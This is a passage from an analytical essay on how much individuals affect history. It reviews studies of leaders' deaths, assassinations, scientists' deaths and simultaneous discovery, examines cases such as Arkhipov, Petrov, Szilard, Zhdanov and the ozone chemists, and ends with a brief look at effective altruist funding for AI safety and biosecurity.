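Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. They concentrated on 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents, most often from heart disease. The timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the state of the economy, so any unusual change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

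Growth varies a great deal anyway. In these countries its standard deviation was about 6 percentage points a year, so even if leaders made no difference, the change from one five-year average to the next would have a variance of

6²/5 + 6²/5 = 14.4,

or a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Around the 57 deaths, the variance was 31% higher than chance alone would produce. If the quality of leaders has a standard deviation of θ, replacing one leader with another adds 2θ² to the variance. So 2θ² is about 0.31 × 14.4, or 4.5, and θ is about 1.5 points of growth a year. Over ten years, an extra 1.5 points makes an economy about 16% larger.

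The effect appeared in autocracies, where it was about 2.1 points, but not in democracies. Jones and Olken found a strong effect for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties but could not detect one for the fifteen who ruled with them. However, two of the more dramatic changes in growth followed the deaths of men who ruled through communist parties. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death.

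The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Depending on the test, chance would produce a result this strong about 2% or 6% of the time. The finding about democracies rests on only 22 deaths, so a modest effect could easily have been missed. Jones and Olken also found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that the study might have missed a real change.

Across all 57 deaths, growth did not rise or fall on average. Leaders mattered, but a leader's death did not predict whether growth would improve or worsen, and neither did the leader's age or time in office.

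### Governors, mayors, chief executives and coaches

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different method that doesn't rely on leaders' deaths. They measured how closely changes in an outcome matched changes of leader, then shuffled the order in which the leaders served and measured again. If leaders don't matter, the real order should fit no better than the shuffled ones. For world leaders and economic growth, the real order fitted better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffled orders. The implied effect was again about 1.5 percentage points a year.

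They applied the same test to several other jobs.

| Position | Outcome | Evidence that individuals matter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of countries that were always autocracies | Economic growth | Some |
| Leaders of countries that changed between autocracy and democracy | Economic growth | Strong |
| Leaders of countries that were always democracies | Economic growth | Little |
| US state governors | Income and employment | Little |
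| US state governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime | Yes |
| Mayors of large US cities | Income, jobs, city payrolls, crime | None |
| Chief executives of large US companies | Nine financial measures | One of the nine |
| Coaches in six American sports leagues | Games won | Yes, in all six |

The single positive result for chief executives may be due to chance. If there were no real effects, nine independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would still produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

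Even the effect of world leaders on economic growth is smaller than it may sound. Berry and Fowler attribute about 24% of the variation in growth to them. But if leaders' effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and annual growth has one of 6, leaders account for only (1.5/6)², or about 6%, of the year-to-year variance. Wars, harvests, export prices and other factors account for the rest.

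All these studies compare leaders with the people who replaced them or came before them, so they measure something close to counterfactual impact. A good leader will show no effect in these studies if the likely successor is just as good. Berry and Fowler suggest this as one explanation for the result in democracies, which may choose leaders of similar quality.

Easterly and Pennings disagree with what both studies found about democracies. In *Leader Value Added*, they estimate each leader's contribution separately and find that autocrats are no more likely than democratic leaders to have a statistically significant effect. Few leaders of either kind have one, and many of those who do are surprising. They also find that average growth during a leader's time in office, the obvious way to judge them, is a largely useless measure of the leader's contribution.

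### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Someone who holds no office can still change who runs a country by assassinating its leader. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) found 298 reported attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. It compared the successes with failures in which the attacker had fired the gun or set off the bomb. Whether such an attack succeeds is often a matter of luck. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had stopped him from flying and he had to catch a train.

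A country whose autocrat was assassinated was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy by the following year than one whose autocrat survived an attempt. After ten years the gap was 19 points. After twenty years the gap in moves to democracy was much smaller, although leaders were still more likely to take and leave power lawfully. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on institutions.

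The results for war are weaker and mixed. A leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts and shorten large wars already under way, but both results were of borderline statistical significance. A leader's death had no measurable effect on whether new wars began.

So a few centimetres in the path of a bullet can change a country's institutions for at least a decade. The assassins nevertheless had little control over the direction of the change, because about three-quarters of serious attempts fail and failures seem to make democracy slightly less likely. Suppose a successful attack on an autocrat raises the chance of democracy by 10 points and a failed one lowers it by 3. The difference between success and failure is 13 points, but before the attack the expected change is only

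0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 3 = 0.25 points.

These inputs are invented, but Jones and Olken reach a similar conclusion from their data. They estimate that the effects of success and failure roughly offset each other, so attempts make politics less stable but don't move it far in either direction on average. They are less sure of this than of the 13-point gap, because people don't choose at random when to attack a leader.

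### When eminent scientists die

People who hope to prevent catastrophes are more likely to be researchers than politicians. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared about 3,000 small fields in which these scientists had recently published with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. It excluded the eminent scientists' own papers, so that a field would not appear to decline just because its eminent scientist had stopped publishing.

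After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the 8.6% rise amounted to more papers than the 20.7% fall. Within five years, the increase from non-collaborators had fully made up for the collaborators' decline.

Many of the newcomers had never published in the field. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and were less likely to build on the dead scientist's work. The number of their papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

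The eminent scientists had rarely kept these people out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award US government grants for health research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often where the collaborators were close-knit or controlled more of the funding, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

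This is evidence that leading researchers can be very influential, but not always in the way they intend. A scientist who wants her field to flourish may discourage people who would improve it. The same could happen in a young field such as AI safety, where a few founders have shaped the research questions and many researchers know one another, but nobody has tested this.

The study doesn't show that the scientists did more harm than good. It looks at the end of their careers, when some were past their best, and doesn't estimate how the fields would have developed if these scientists had never worked in them. The newcomers published no more papers in total than before, so they must have written less on other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues therefore call the overall effect on society ambiguous, and warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently.

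### Would somebody else have made the discovery?

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. According to Bikard, a researcher who studies simultaneous discoveries, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the first large collection of them in 1922. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had gathered more than 260. He argued that discoveries come mostly from the state of knowledge at the time, so if one person doesn't make them, another soon will.

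A list of examples can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it. In one, Bikard searched a database of medical research for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite together in the same brackets, and found 10,927. The papers in each pair tended to have similar wording, and journals had often printed them back to back. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports Clancy's tentative estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that a given invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade, though the studies of inventions disagree widely.

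Better evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a public database to which scientists must submit each structure before publication. The database keeps the structure secret for a few months, so two teams can finish the same work before either learns of the other's. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of all projects. In these cases, the winners brought the discovery forward by months at most.

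In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analysed over 40 million articles and concluded that breakthroughs are usually discovered more than once. They count papers as the same discovery if each independently displaces the same earlier work in later citations. This definition is generous, since two papers can make the same work obsolete for different reasons.

The low figures, on the other hand, understate how replaceable people are. Once a discovery is public, most rivals stop working on it, so those who would have made it three years later never appear in the data. If others had only an 8% chance per decade of replacing a missing inventor, half of all inventions would still be missing after about 80 years, which is hard to believe of most of them. The studies therefore support the idea that others would often have made the same discoveries eventually, but they don't measure how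 long it would have taken, which is what matters if a catastrophe might happen first.

Scientists sometimes think they are easier to replace than they are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to publish first after they had submitted a paper. The average guess was 27%, while the real figure was about 3%. This was a narrow question, though, and the biologists were worrying about credit rather than estimating their importance to the world.

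### Lobbyists and canvassers

A donor may hope to influence the world by paying for persuasion. For a 2009 book, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues randomly chose 98 issues from records of US federal lobbying and followed them. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten of them. When it did change, it usually changed substantially. The side with more money had only a slight advantage, partly because rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side.

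Many lobbyists are paid to keep a policy as it is, and for them four years without change is a success, so the 60% figure isn't a failure rate. But people who want governments to do more about pandemics or AI are usually asking for change, and they should expect to see none for years. Most of the expected benefit of their work comes from the less common cases when policy changes a lot. The study wasn't an experiment, so it can't be used to isolate what one lobbyist or one donation added.

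In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments on persuasion in election campaigns with nine of their own. In such experiments, campaigns contact randomly chosen voters by post, by telephone or at the door, and researchers compare them with voters who were not contacted. Their best estimate of the effect of contact on which candidate people chose in US general elections was zero. Some contacts early in a campaign did change minds, but the effect had faded by election day.

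This result is about persuading people to change sides. Campaigns can get their supporters to vote, so it doesn't affect the earlier estimate for an organiser in New Mexico. Kalla and Broockman also found larger effects in primaries and in votes on specific proposals, where voters can't just follow their party. In 2016 they reported that a single doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Persuasion seems to work best when people don't already have a strong reason to take a side, so it may work better for someone who campaigns on an unfamiliar risk.

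### Rare events and neglected problems

All these methods depend on repetition. Jones and Olken needed 57 leaders' deaths to detect an effect on growth, which can be measured in every country every year. Suppose a programme halved the annual chance of a global catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual standards, a researcher would have to observe about 23,000 years with the programme and another 23,000 without it. We also can't use statistics to assess a decision that nobody has faced before or since, such as Stanislav Petrov's during a Soviet nuclear alarm in 1983, so we have to rely on historians for that.

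A finding of "no effect" therefore means only that any effect was too small for the study to detect. An experiment that compares two groups of 10,000 voters can easily miss a difference of one percentage point. For most purposes a much smaller effect would be negligible, but the expected-value argument for preventing extinction depends on reductions in risk of a thousandth of a percentage point or less. These studies can neither confirm nor rule out effects of that size.

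These studies also track effects for only short periods: five years in the growth study and at most twenty in the assassination study, by which time part of the effect had faded. This is a reason to doubt claims that a change of leader or policy will shape the next thousand years, though it has little bearing on extinction, which is permanent.

These results also may not apply to people who choose neglected problems. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors. A researcher on a famous problem may therefore have several rivals a few months behind. Someone working on a neglected problem may have no rivals for decades, which would make her much harder to replace than the scientists in these studies. But others may have neglected the problem because it is impossible to solve or doesn't matter, and one has to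 look at the problem itself to find out.

### Averages and particular people

In nearly all this evidence, some people have much more influence than others. An autocrat without a party can change the growth of a whole country, while mayors seem to make little difference to the growth of their cities. Azoulay and colleagues drew their sample from 12,935 scientists, only about 5% of those in their line of work, and a death had a larger effect when the scientist had been especially eminent.

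An average can therefore be a poor estimate of almost everyone's individual effect. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem and together prevent 1,000 deaths, an average of one each, but ten of them account for 600. Those ten prevent 60 deaths each, and the other 990 people prevent about 0.4 each. Someone who has no idea which group they will belong to can reasonably expect to prevent one death, but that estimate no longer applies once they know more about their position.

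An ordinary donor or junior researcher can't infer their own influence from that of a president or a Nobel laureate, nor conclude that they have none because most canvassers change no votes. They can judge it better by asking who would do the work otherwise, how soon, and whether anyone can block it. Individuals have the clearest effects where few people can stop them, which also means few people can correct their mistakes. Jones and Olken point out that democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique, but might also have held back Deng Xiaoping's successful ones in China.

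Looking back at one's own results is a poor substitute for asking these questions. If a country's growth under a president is almost no evidence of what the president contributed, a researcher can't take much credit just because her field has flourished since she joined it. The field may have been about to grow anyway, and she may have joined it for that reason.

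## Historical cases: people who may have averted or hastened catastrophe

Even when a decision happened only once, historians can ask what the person had the power to do, what they knew, what would probably have happened otherwise, and how much others contributed. The cases below concern two Soviet officers, a physicist, a virologist and two chemists. Popular versions of their stories often give one person more credit than the documents and witnesses support.

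### Arkhipov on the submarine B-59

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo among its ordinary ones. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of their brigade, was aboard one of them, B-59. On 27 October American ships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The American crews didn't know it had a nuclear weapon.

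In the popular version, told for example on the nuclear weapons blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), three officers voted on whether to fire the nuclear torpedo, and only Arkhipov refused. The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) calls him the reason most people alive today exist.

The story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on B-59, whose account mentions no vote. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C and men fainting from the bad air. After about four hours of explosions, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that war might already have started. He then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Burr and Blanton (2002),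 in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov thought an accident was the greater danger.

Later testimony describes a second crisis, after B-59 had surfaced. According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, American planes flew low over the submarine with searchlights and fired their guns close to it. Savitsky thought the war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *The world's narrow escape from nuclear war*, says the signal was an apology and attributes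 the escape to "dumb luck", because a searchlight stuck in the hatch gave Arkhipov time to read it. Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign on the destroyer *Cony*, sent the apology. *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arms Control Wonk's review of Plokhy's book, treats Slaughter as a second hero and points out that Plokhy doesn't confirm the vote.

The later accounts conflict. The National Security Archive holds that Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, while the review quotes that officer passing it on. None of the men who described the order saw what happened on the tower. Savitsky died before the story came out, and Arkhipov spoke about it in public only once. In that talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), he said nothing about his own role and complained that the press was defaming Soviet commanders. He claimed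 that the searchlights had blinded the captain, who couldn't give any orders. But he also said that a commander might instinctively have dived, and then nobody would have asked whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or past it.

It is hard to say what would have happened without Arkhipov. Savitsky might have calmed down on his own, or another officer might have read the signal. A few days later, the American pursuit also forced two of the other submarines to the surface, and neither fired, although Arkhipov wasn't on board. To impress the political officer, the captain of one ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, and a security officer told him he couldn't arm the nuclear one without permission from headquarters. But the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an attack breached the hull. The captains also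 say they never received the American notice explaining that the depth charges were harmless signals.

Burr and Blanton believe the United States would have answered with nuclear weapons if Savitsky had fired. That might have led to a general war, but both Kennedy and Khrushchev badly wanted to avoid one. Suppose that without Arkhipov there was a 20% chance of a launch, and a 50% chance that a launch would lead to a war that killed 200 million people. He then reduced the chance of war by ten percentage points and saved 20 million lives in expectation. These numbers are guesses, but with almost any reasonable ones he did an extraordinary amount of good, even though nuclear war would probably have been avoided without him. Peace News, a British pacifist paper that had earlier told the simpler story, later corrected it but still concluded that he had played a key part, which the evidence supports.

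### Petrov and the false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says the incident "nearly led to nuclear war". Russia Matters, a Harvard project, credits his decision with preventing a war that could have killed a hundred million people on the first day.

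Petrov was unusually well qualified to judge the alarm because he spent most of his work time improving the warning system's software. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, emphasises Petrov's intuition, but Petrov also had good reasons to doubt the alarm. He didn't expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

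People agree that Petrov made the right call under great pressure, but disagree about what would have happened if he had got it wrong. He could have prevented a war only if the Soviet Union was ready to launch its missiles on a warning alone, as the United States was. But Soviet planners had organised their forces to survive an attack and then retaliate. In the 1980s they were working towards launching missiles while an attack was under way, but even under that plan they intended to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

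Petrov also wasn't the last person who could have stopped a launch. The computers sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. Someone there would very probably have recognised the mistake. If nobody had, the most drastic likely response would have been a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate without launching anything.

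This makes the popular claim much too strong, but Petrov still had some influence. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, relations with the United States were very bad, and frightened leaders don't always follow their plans. If a wrong report from Petrov would have raised the chance of war by one in a thousand, and the war would have killed 200 million people, his judgement saved 200,000 lives in expectation.

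Arkhipov and Petrov both had influence because they held a particular post at a dangerous moment. Neither had sought the post to prevent a catastrophe, and few people could plan a career around such a chance. It is more practical to improve the odds for whoever is on duty. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute that has studied the 1983 alarm, stresses the role of people as gatekeepers and the need for calmer relations between states.

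### Szilard and the atomic bomb

Leo Szilard tried twice to change history. In 1933 the Hungarian physicist thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. He patented the idea in 1934, more than four years before anyone identified fission, the process that made it possible. Few people have foreseen a dangerous technology so early, although the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) notes that parts of the patent were scientifically wrong.

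By 1939 Szilard feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb. He wrote a letter warning President Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein, whose name carried far more weight, to sign it. Roosevelt then set up a committee on uranium. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History writes in its history of the letter that there is "no doubt" the letter was vital.

The historian Alex Wellerstein disagrees in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014). By early 1941 the committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. Wellerstein thinks that if the work had continued on that basis, the United States probably wouldn't have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. Britain prompted the change, after its own committee found that a bomb would be much easier to build. The British emissary Mark Oliphant got the attention of Vannevar Bush, an influential American science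 administrator, who took over the work in late 1941. Full production began to take shape the next year. Roosevelt had also heard about fission before he received the letter.

Wellerstein has the better case, because he traces what the committee did, while the museum relies mostly on the order of events. But the letter could have mattered by speeding up the bomb project a little. The first bomb was ready in July 1945 and the war ended in August. If American scientists had started with less preparation and finished a few months later, the war might have ended before anyone used the bomb.

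Szilard was also wrong about the race, since German scientists never came close to building a bomb. The forum post *Are you really in a race?* presents this as a warning to people who believe they must build advanced AI before a rival does. Szilard's fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when chemists in Berlin had just discovered fission and nobody outside Germany knew how far a German bomb project would get. But the project he helped to start continued after the German threat had disappeared.

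In the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilard tried to prevent the bomb's use against Japan. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who refused to pass it on to President Truman. In July he organised *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which 69 colleagues in Chicago signed. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. It also warned that the first country to use them might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale".

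General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and then held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and it reached neither the secretary nor Truman. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, Robert Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. Most of the project's workers couldn't have signed it because they didn't know they were making a bomb. Groves also looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that he wrote to Churchill's science adviser about the adviser's past meeting with Szilard.

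The petition would probably have failed even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan didn't accept them. Truman could have said he had largely met the petition's condition, although the declaration didn't mention the atomic bomb or say whether the emperor could stay. Lilli Hornig, a Los Alamos chemist, supported the petition but thought the military had decided long before to use the bomb.

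Szilard had less influence in 1945 than in 1939, although he understood the technology better and was now one of the project's leading physicists. In 1939 hardly anyone in government had a view about atomic bombs, so a letter could prompt action. By 1945 a general ran an enormous organisation, and Szilard's knowledge gave him no power over its decisions. People who help to start a dangerous project because they trust themselves to steer it later can expect the same difficulty.

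### Zhdanov and smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist and deputy health minister of the Soviet Union, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate the disease. The WHO's governing assembly agreed to a study that year and committed to eradication in 1959. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

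Some effective altruists think this makes Zhdanov the most beneficial person in history. The EA Forum's *Viktor Zhdanov* names MacAskill and Gordon Irlam among them. Irlam's *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* (2012) considers whether the credit should go to D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who led the campaign from 1967. Irlam instead credits whoever created Henderson's job and set its purpose, and concludes that this was "one man, Viktor Zhdanov".

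There is no obvious reason to stop at Zhdanov when assigning credit, though. The Soviet Union had sent no delegation to the assembly since the WHO's founding ten years earlier. Manela explains in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the Soviets sent Zhdanov because Nikita Khrushchev had adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. By Irlam's reasoning, we could give the credit to Khrushchev, or to whoever helped him to power. Each of them may have been necessary, so Shapley values would divide the credit among many people.

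The idea of eradication wasn't new either. The countries of the Americas had begun a regional campaign in 1950, and according to the Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization*, it had eliminated smallpox from Mexico, Central America and several South American countries by 1958. Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first director-general, proposed a worldwide programme in 1953. After two years of debate, the assembly rejected it as unrealistic.

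Zhdanov succeeded where Chisholm had failed, partly because he had more to offer. He could argue that freeze-dried vaccine would survive transport in hot countries, and the Soviet Union promised 25 million doses. It was also hard to turn down a superpower that was returning to the WHO. Works in Progress' *The story of Viktor Zhdanov* describes his argument as so convincing that the vote was unanimous. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, describe a majority vote and intense diplomatic negotiations, and emphasise the work of involving regional offices and national governments.

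Agreeing to eradicate smallpox required little of governments. For several years the programme was short of money and made slow progress, until the World Health Assembly narrowly approved a larger budget in 1966. Around the same time William Foege, an American doctor in Nigeria who was short of vaccine, began to vaccinate people around each outbreak instead of trying to reach everybody. This method became central to the campaign. Tens of thousands of health workers then had to find the remaining cases, sometimes during wars.

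The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with global catastrophes, gave Zhdanov and Foege an award in 2020, citing a UNICEF estimate that smallpox eradication had saved close to 200 million lives. That averages five million a year over the forty years since 1980, whereas the WHO estimated that smallpox killed about two million people in 1967. The higher figure may be right for a world with a larger population than in 1967 and little vaccination. But many countries would have kept vaccinating without eradication, so it probably overstates the number of lives eradication saved.

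Zhdanov's counterfactual impact is smaller still. If he had never made his proposal, someone else might have made a successful one later, since the vaccine worked and several regions had already eliminated the disease. If he brought eradication forward by five years, at a time when smallpox was killing two million people a year, he saved about ten million lives, one-twentieth of the number in the award. That is still a remarkable result for one official, and the true figure could be much higher if his proposal took advantage of a rare political opportunity.

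### Molina, Rowland and the ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1928 the American engineer Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to replace the poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators. CFCs seemed safe, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. By the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock had found them in the air even over remote parts of the Atlantic.

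Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would eventually happen to these gases. In a paper in *Nature* in June 1974, they argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

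ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so it can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Because CFCs last for decades, the damage would continue long after people stopped making them.

Other scientists were close behind. Paul Crutzen had already shown that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone in a similar way, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had worked out the chlorine reactions while studying rocket exhaust. Someone else would probably have connected these results with CFCs within a few years. Molina and Rowland used the time they gained to call publicly for an end to the release of CFCs and to explain their findings to politicians and reporters. Many American consumers stopped buying sprays containing CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most of them.

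Then progress slowed. CFC producers argued that the theory was unproven and regulation would be costly. DuPont, the largest, had promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health, but it cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss also rose and fell as chemists revised their models, which made it easier to delay action.

In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. Nobody had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had expected a slower loss spread across the world, and didn't know about the reactions on icy clouds that make chlorine so destructive over Antarctica. The British team could see the change because the survey had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, before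 anyone had a reason to worry about CFCs.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, had kept the negotiations going, and diplomats had designed the treaty so that countries could tighten it as the science improved. Member countries tightened it repeatedly and created a fund to help poorer countries comply, and every country eventually joined.

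Both scientific evidence and commercial interest led the industry to help in the end. In 1986 American producers came out in favour of international limits because they feared that the United States would otherwise regulate them alone and leave the market to foreign competitors. DuPont also had the resources to develop substitutes and could expect to sell them at higher prices. It announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs altogether, after a scientific panel found that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica.

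In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, that world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. Scientists expect the actual ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over Antarctica. The simulation estimates the benefit of the entire effort to regulate CFCs, compared with no regulation. It doesn't isolate Molina and Rowland's contribution, because the discovery of the ozone hole would probably have led to some regulation without them.

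### Learning from famous cases

We remember most of these people because things turned out well. Suppose 1,000 scientists each warn a government about a danger, and five of the warnings prevent a disaster. Historians will write about those five. Their readers might think such warnings usually work, when 99.5% of them prevented no disaster. Some of the other 995 were wrong about the danger, some were right but nobody listened, and a few may have made things worse. We would need all 1,000 cases to estimate the chance that a new warning will succeed.

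People can also help prevent a catastrophe without becoming known for it. A programmer who fixed a fault in a warning system before it caused a false alarm would have done more good than an officer who recognised the alarm as false, but there would be no story to tell. A collection of stories about heroes therefore overstates how often people succeed and leaves out much of the most effective prevention.

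Near-misses are also hard to interpret because nobody can rerun 27 October 1962 without Arkhipov and count how often Savitsky fires. Every nuclear crisis that historians have described ended without a nuclear war, but such a war might have left few historians to describe it. Our record of peaceful endings is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The fame of a case may also depend on who found it useful. Wellerstein points out that after the war, the US government inserted Einstein's letter into many copies of its official report on the bomb. Einstein was a famous pacifist, so his support made the project easier to defend. By contrast, Soviet submariners tried to suppress B-59's story for almost forty years.

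Even with these limits, the cases show that influence, good intentions and control don't always come together.

| Person | Intention | Likely influence | Control over the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov | To stop a mistaken attack | Possibly enormous, for a few minutes | Good |
| Petrov | To report correctly | Small change in the risk of a huge disaster | Good |
| Szilard in 1939 | To deter Germany | Some, mainly on timing | Poor |
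| Szilard in 1945 | To restrain the use of the bomb | Almost none | None |
| Zhdanov | To eradicate smallpox | Very large, shared with many others | Good |
| Midgley | To make refrigerators safer | Very large | None over the damage to ozone |
| Molina and Rowland | To protect the ozone layer | Large, mainly on timing | Good |

Zhdanov, Molina and Rowland come closest to doing what people who work to prevent catastrophes hope to do. They chose a problem, could foresee the direction of their influence, and lived to see results. But they had advantages that work on newer dangers often lacks. Health workers could count smallpox cases, and chemists could measure chlorine and ozone, so people learned within years whether their efforts were helping and could correct them. Both campaigns also needed thousands of people and the agreement of governments, so others had many chances to object. Szilard's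 project, by contrast, was secret, and by the time he objected, the people who could have stopped it were free to ignore him.

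## The observed record of effective altruists working on catastrophe

Nobody can count the catastrophes that effective altruists have prevented in the way that health workers could count cases of smallpox. Most of their work on catastrophes concerns AI and pandemics, and the disasters they fear most haven't happened yet. We can observe their activity, such as money spent and people trained, and some intermediate results, such as a new law or a test that finds a dangerous fault. But global catastrophes are too rare for statistics to show whether these have reduced the risk, so that is mostly a matter of argument.

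### A billion dollars a year

The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors. Its spending on catastrophic risks has grown very fast, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

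| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Redwood Research, which develops ways to use AI models safely even if they can't be trusted, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years.

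Coefficient Giving expects powerful AI soon and has sped up its decisions. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. Fewer people therefore have a chance to notice a mistake, which matters most for grants that could do harm.

Greaves and MacAskill supposed that spending $1 billion on AI safety, now roughly one funder's annual budget, would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If they are right, the money is very well spent, but no one could detect an effect of that size. Coefficient Giving treats the sums it gives only as a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding.

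### From *Superintelligence* to government testing

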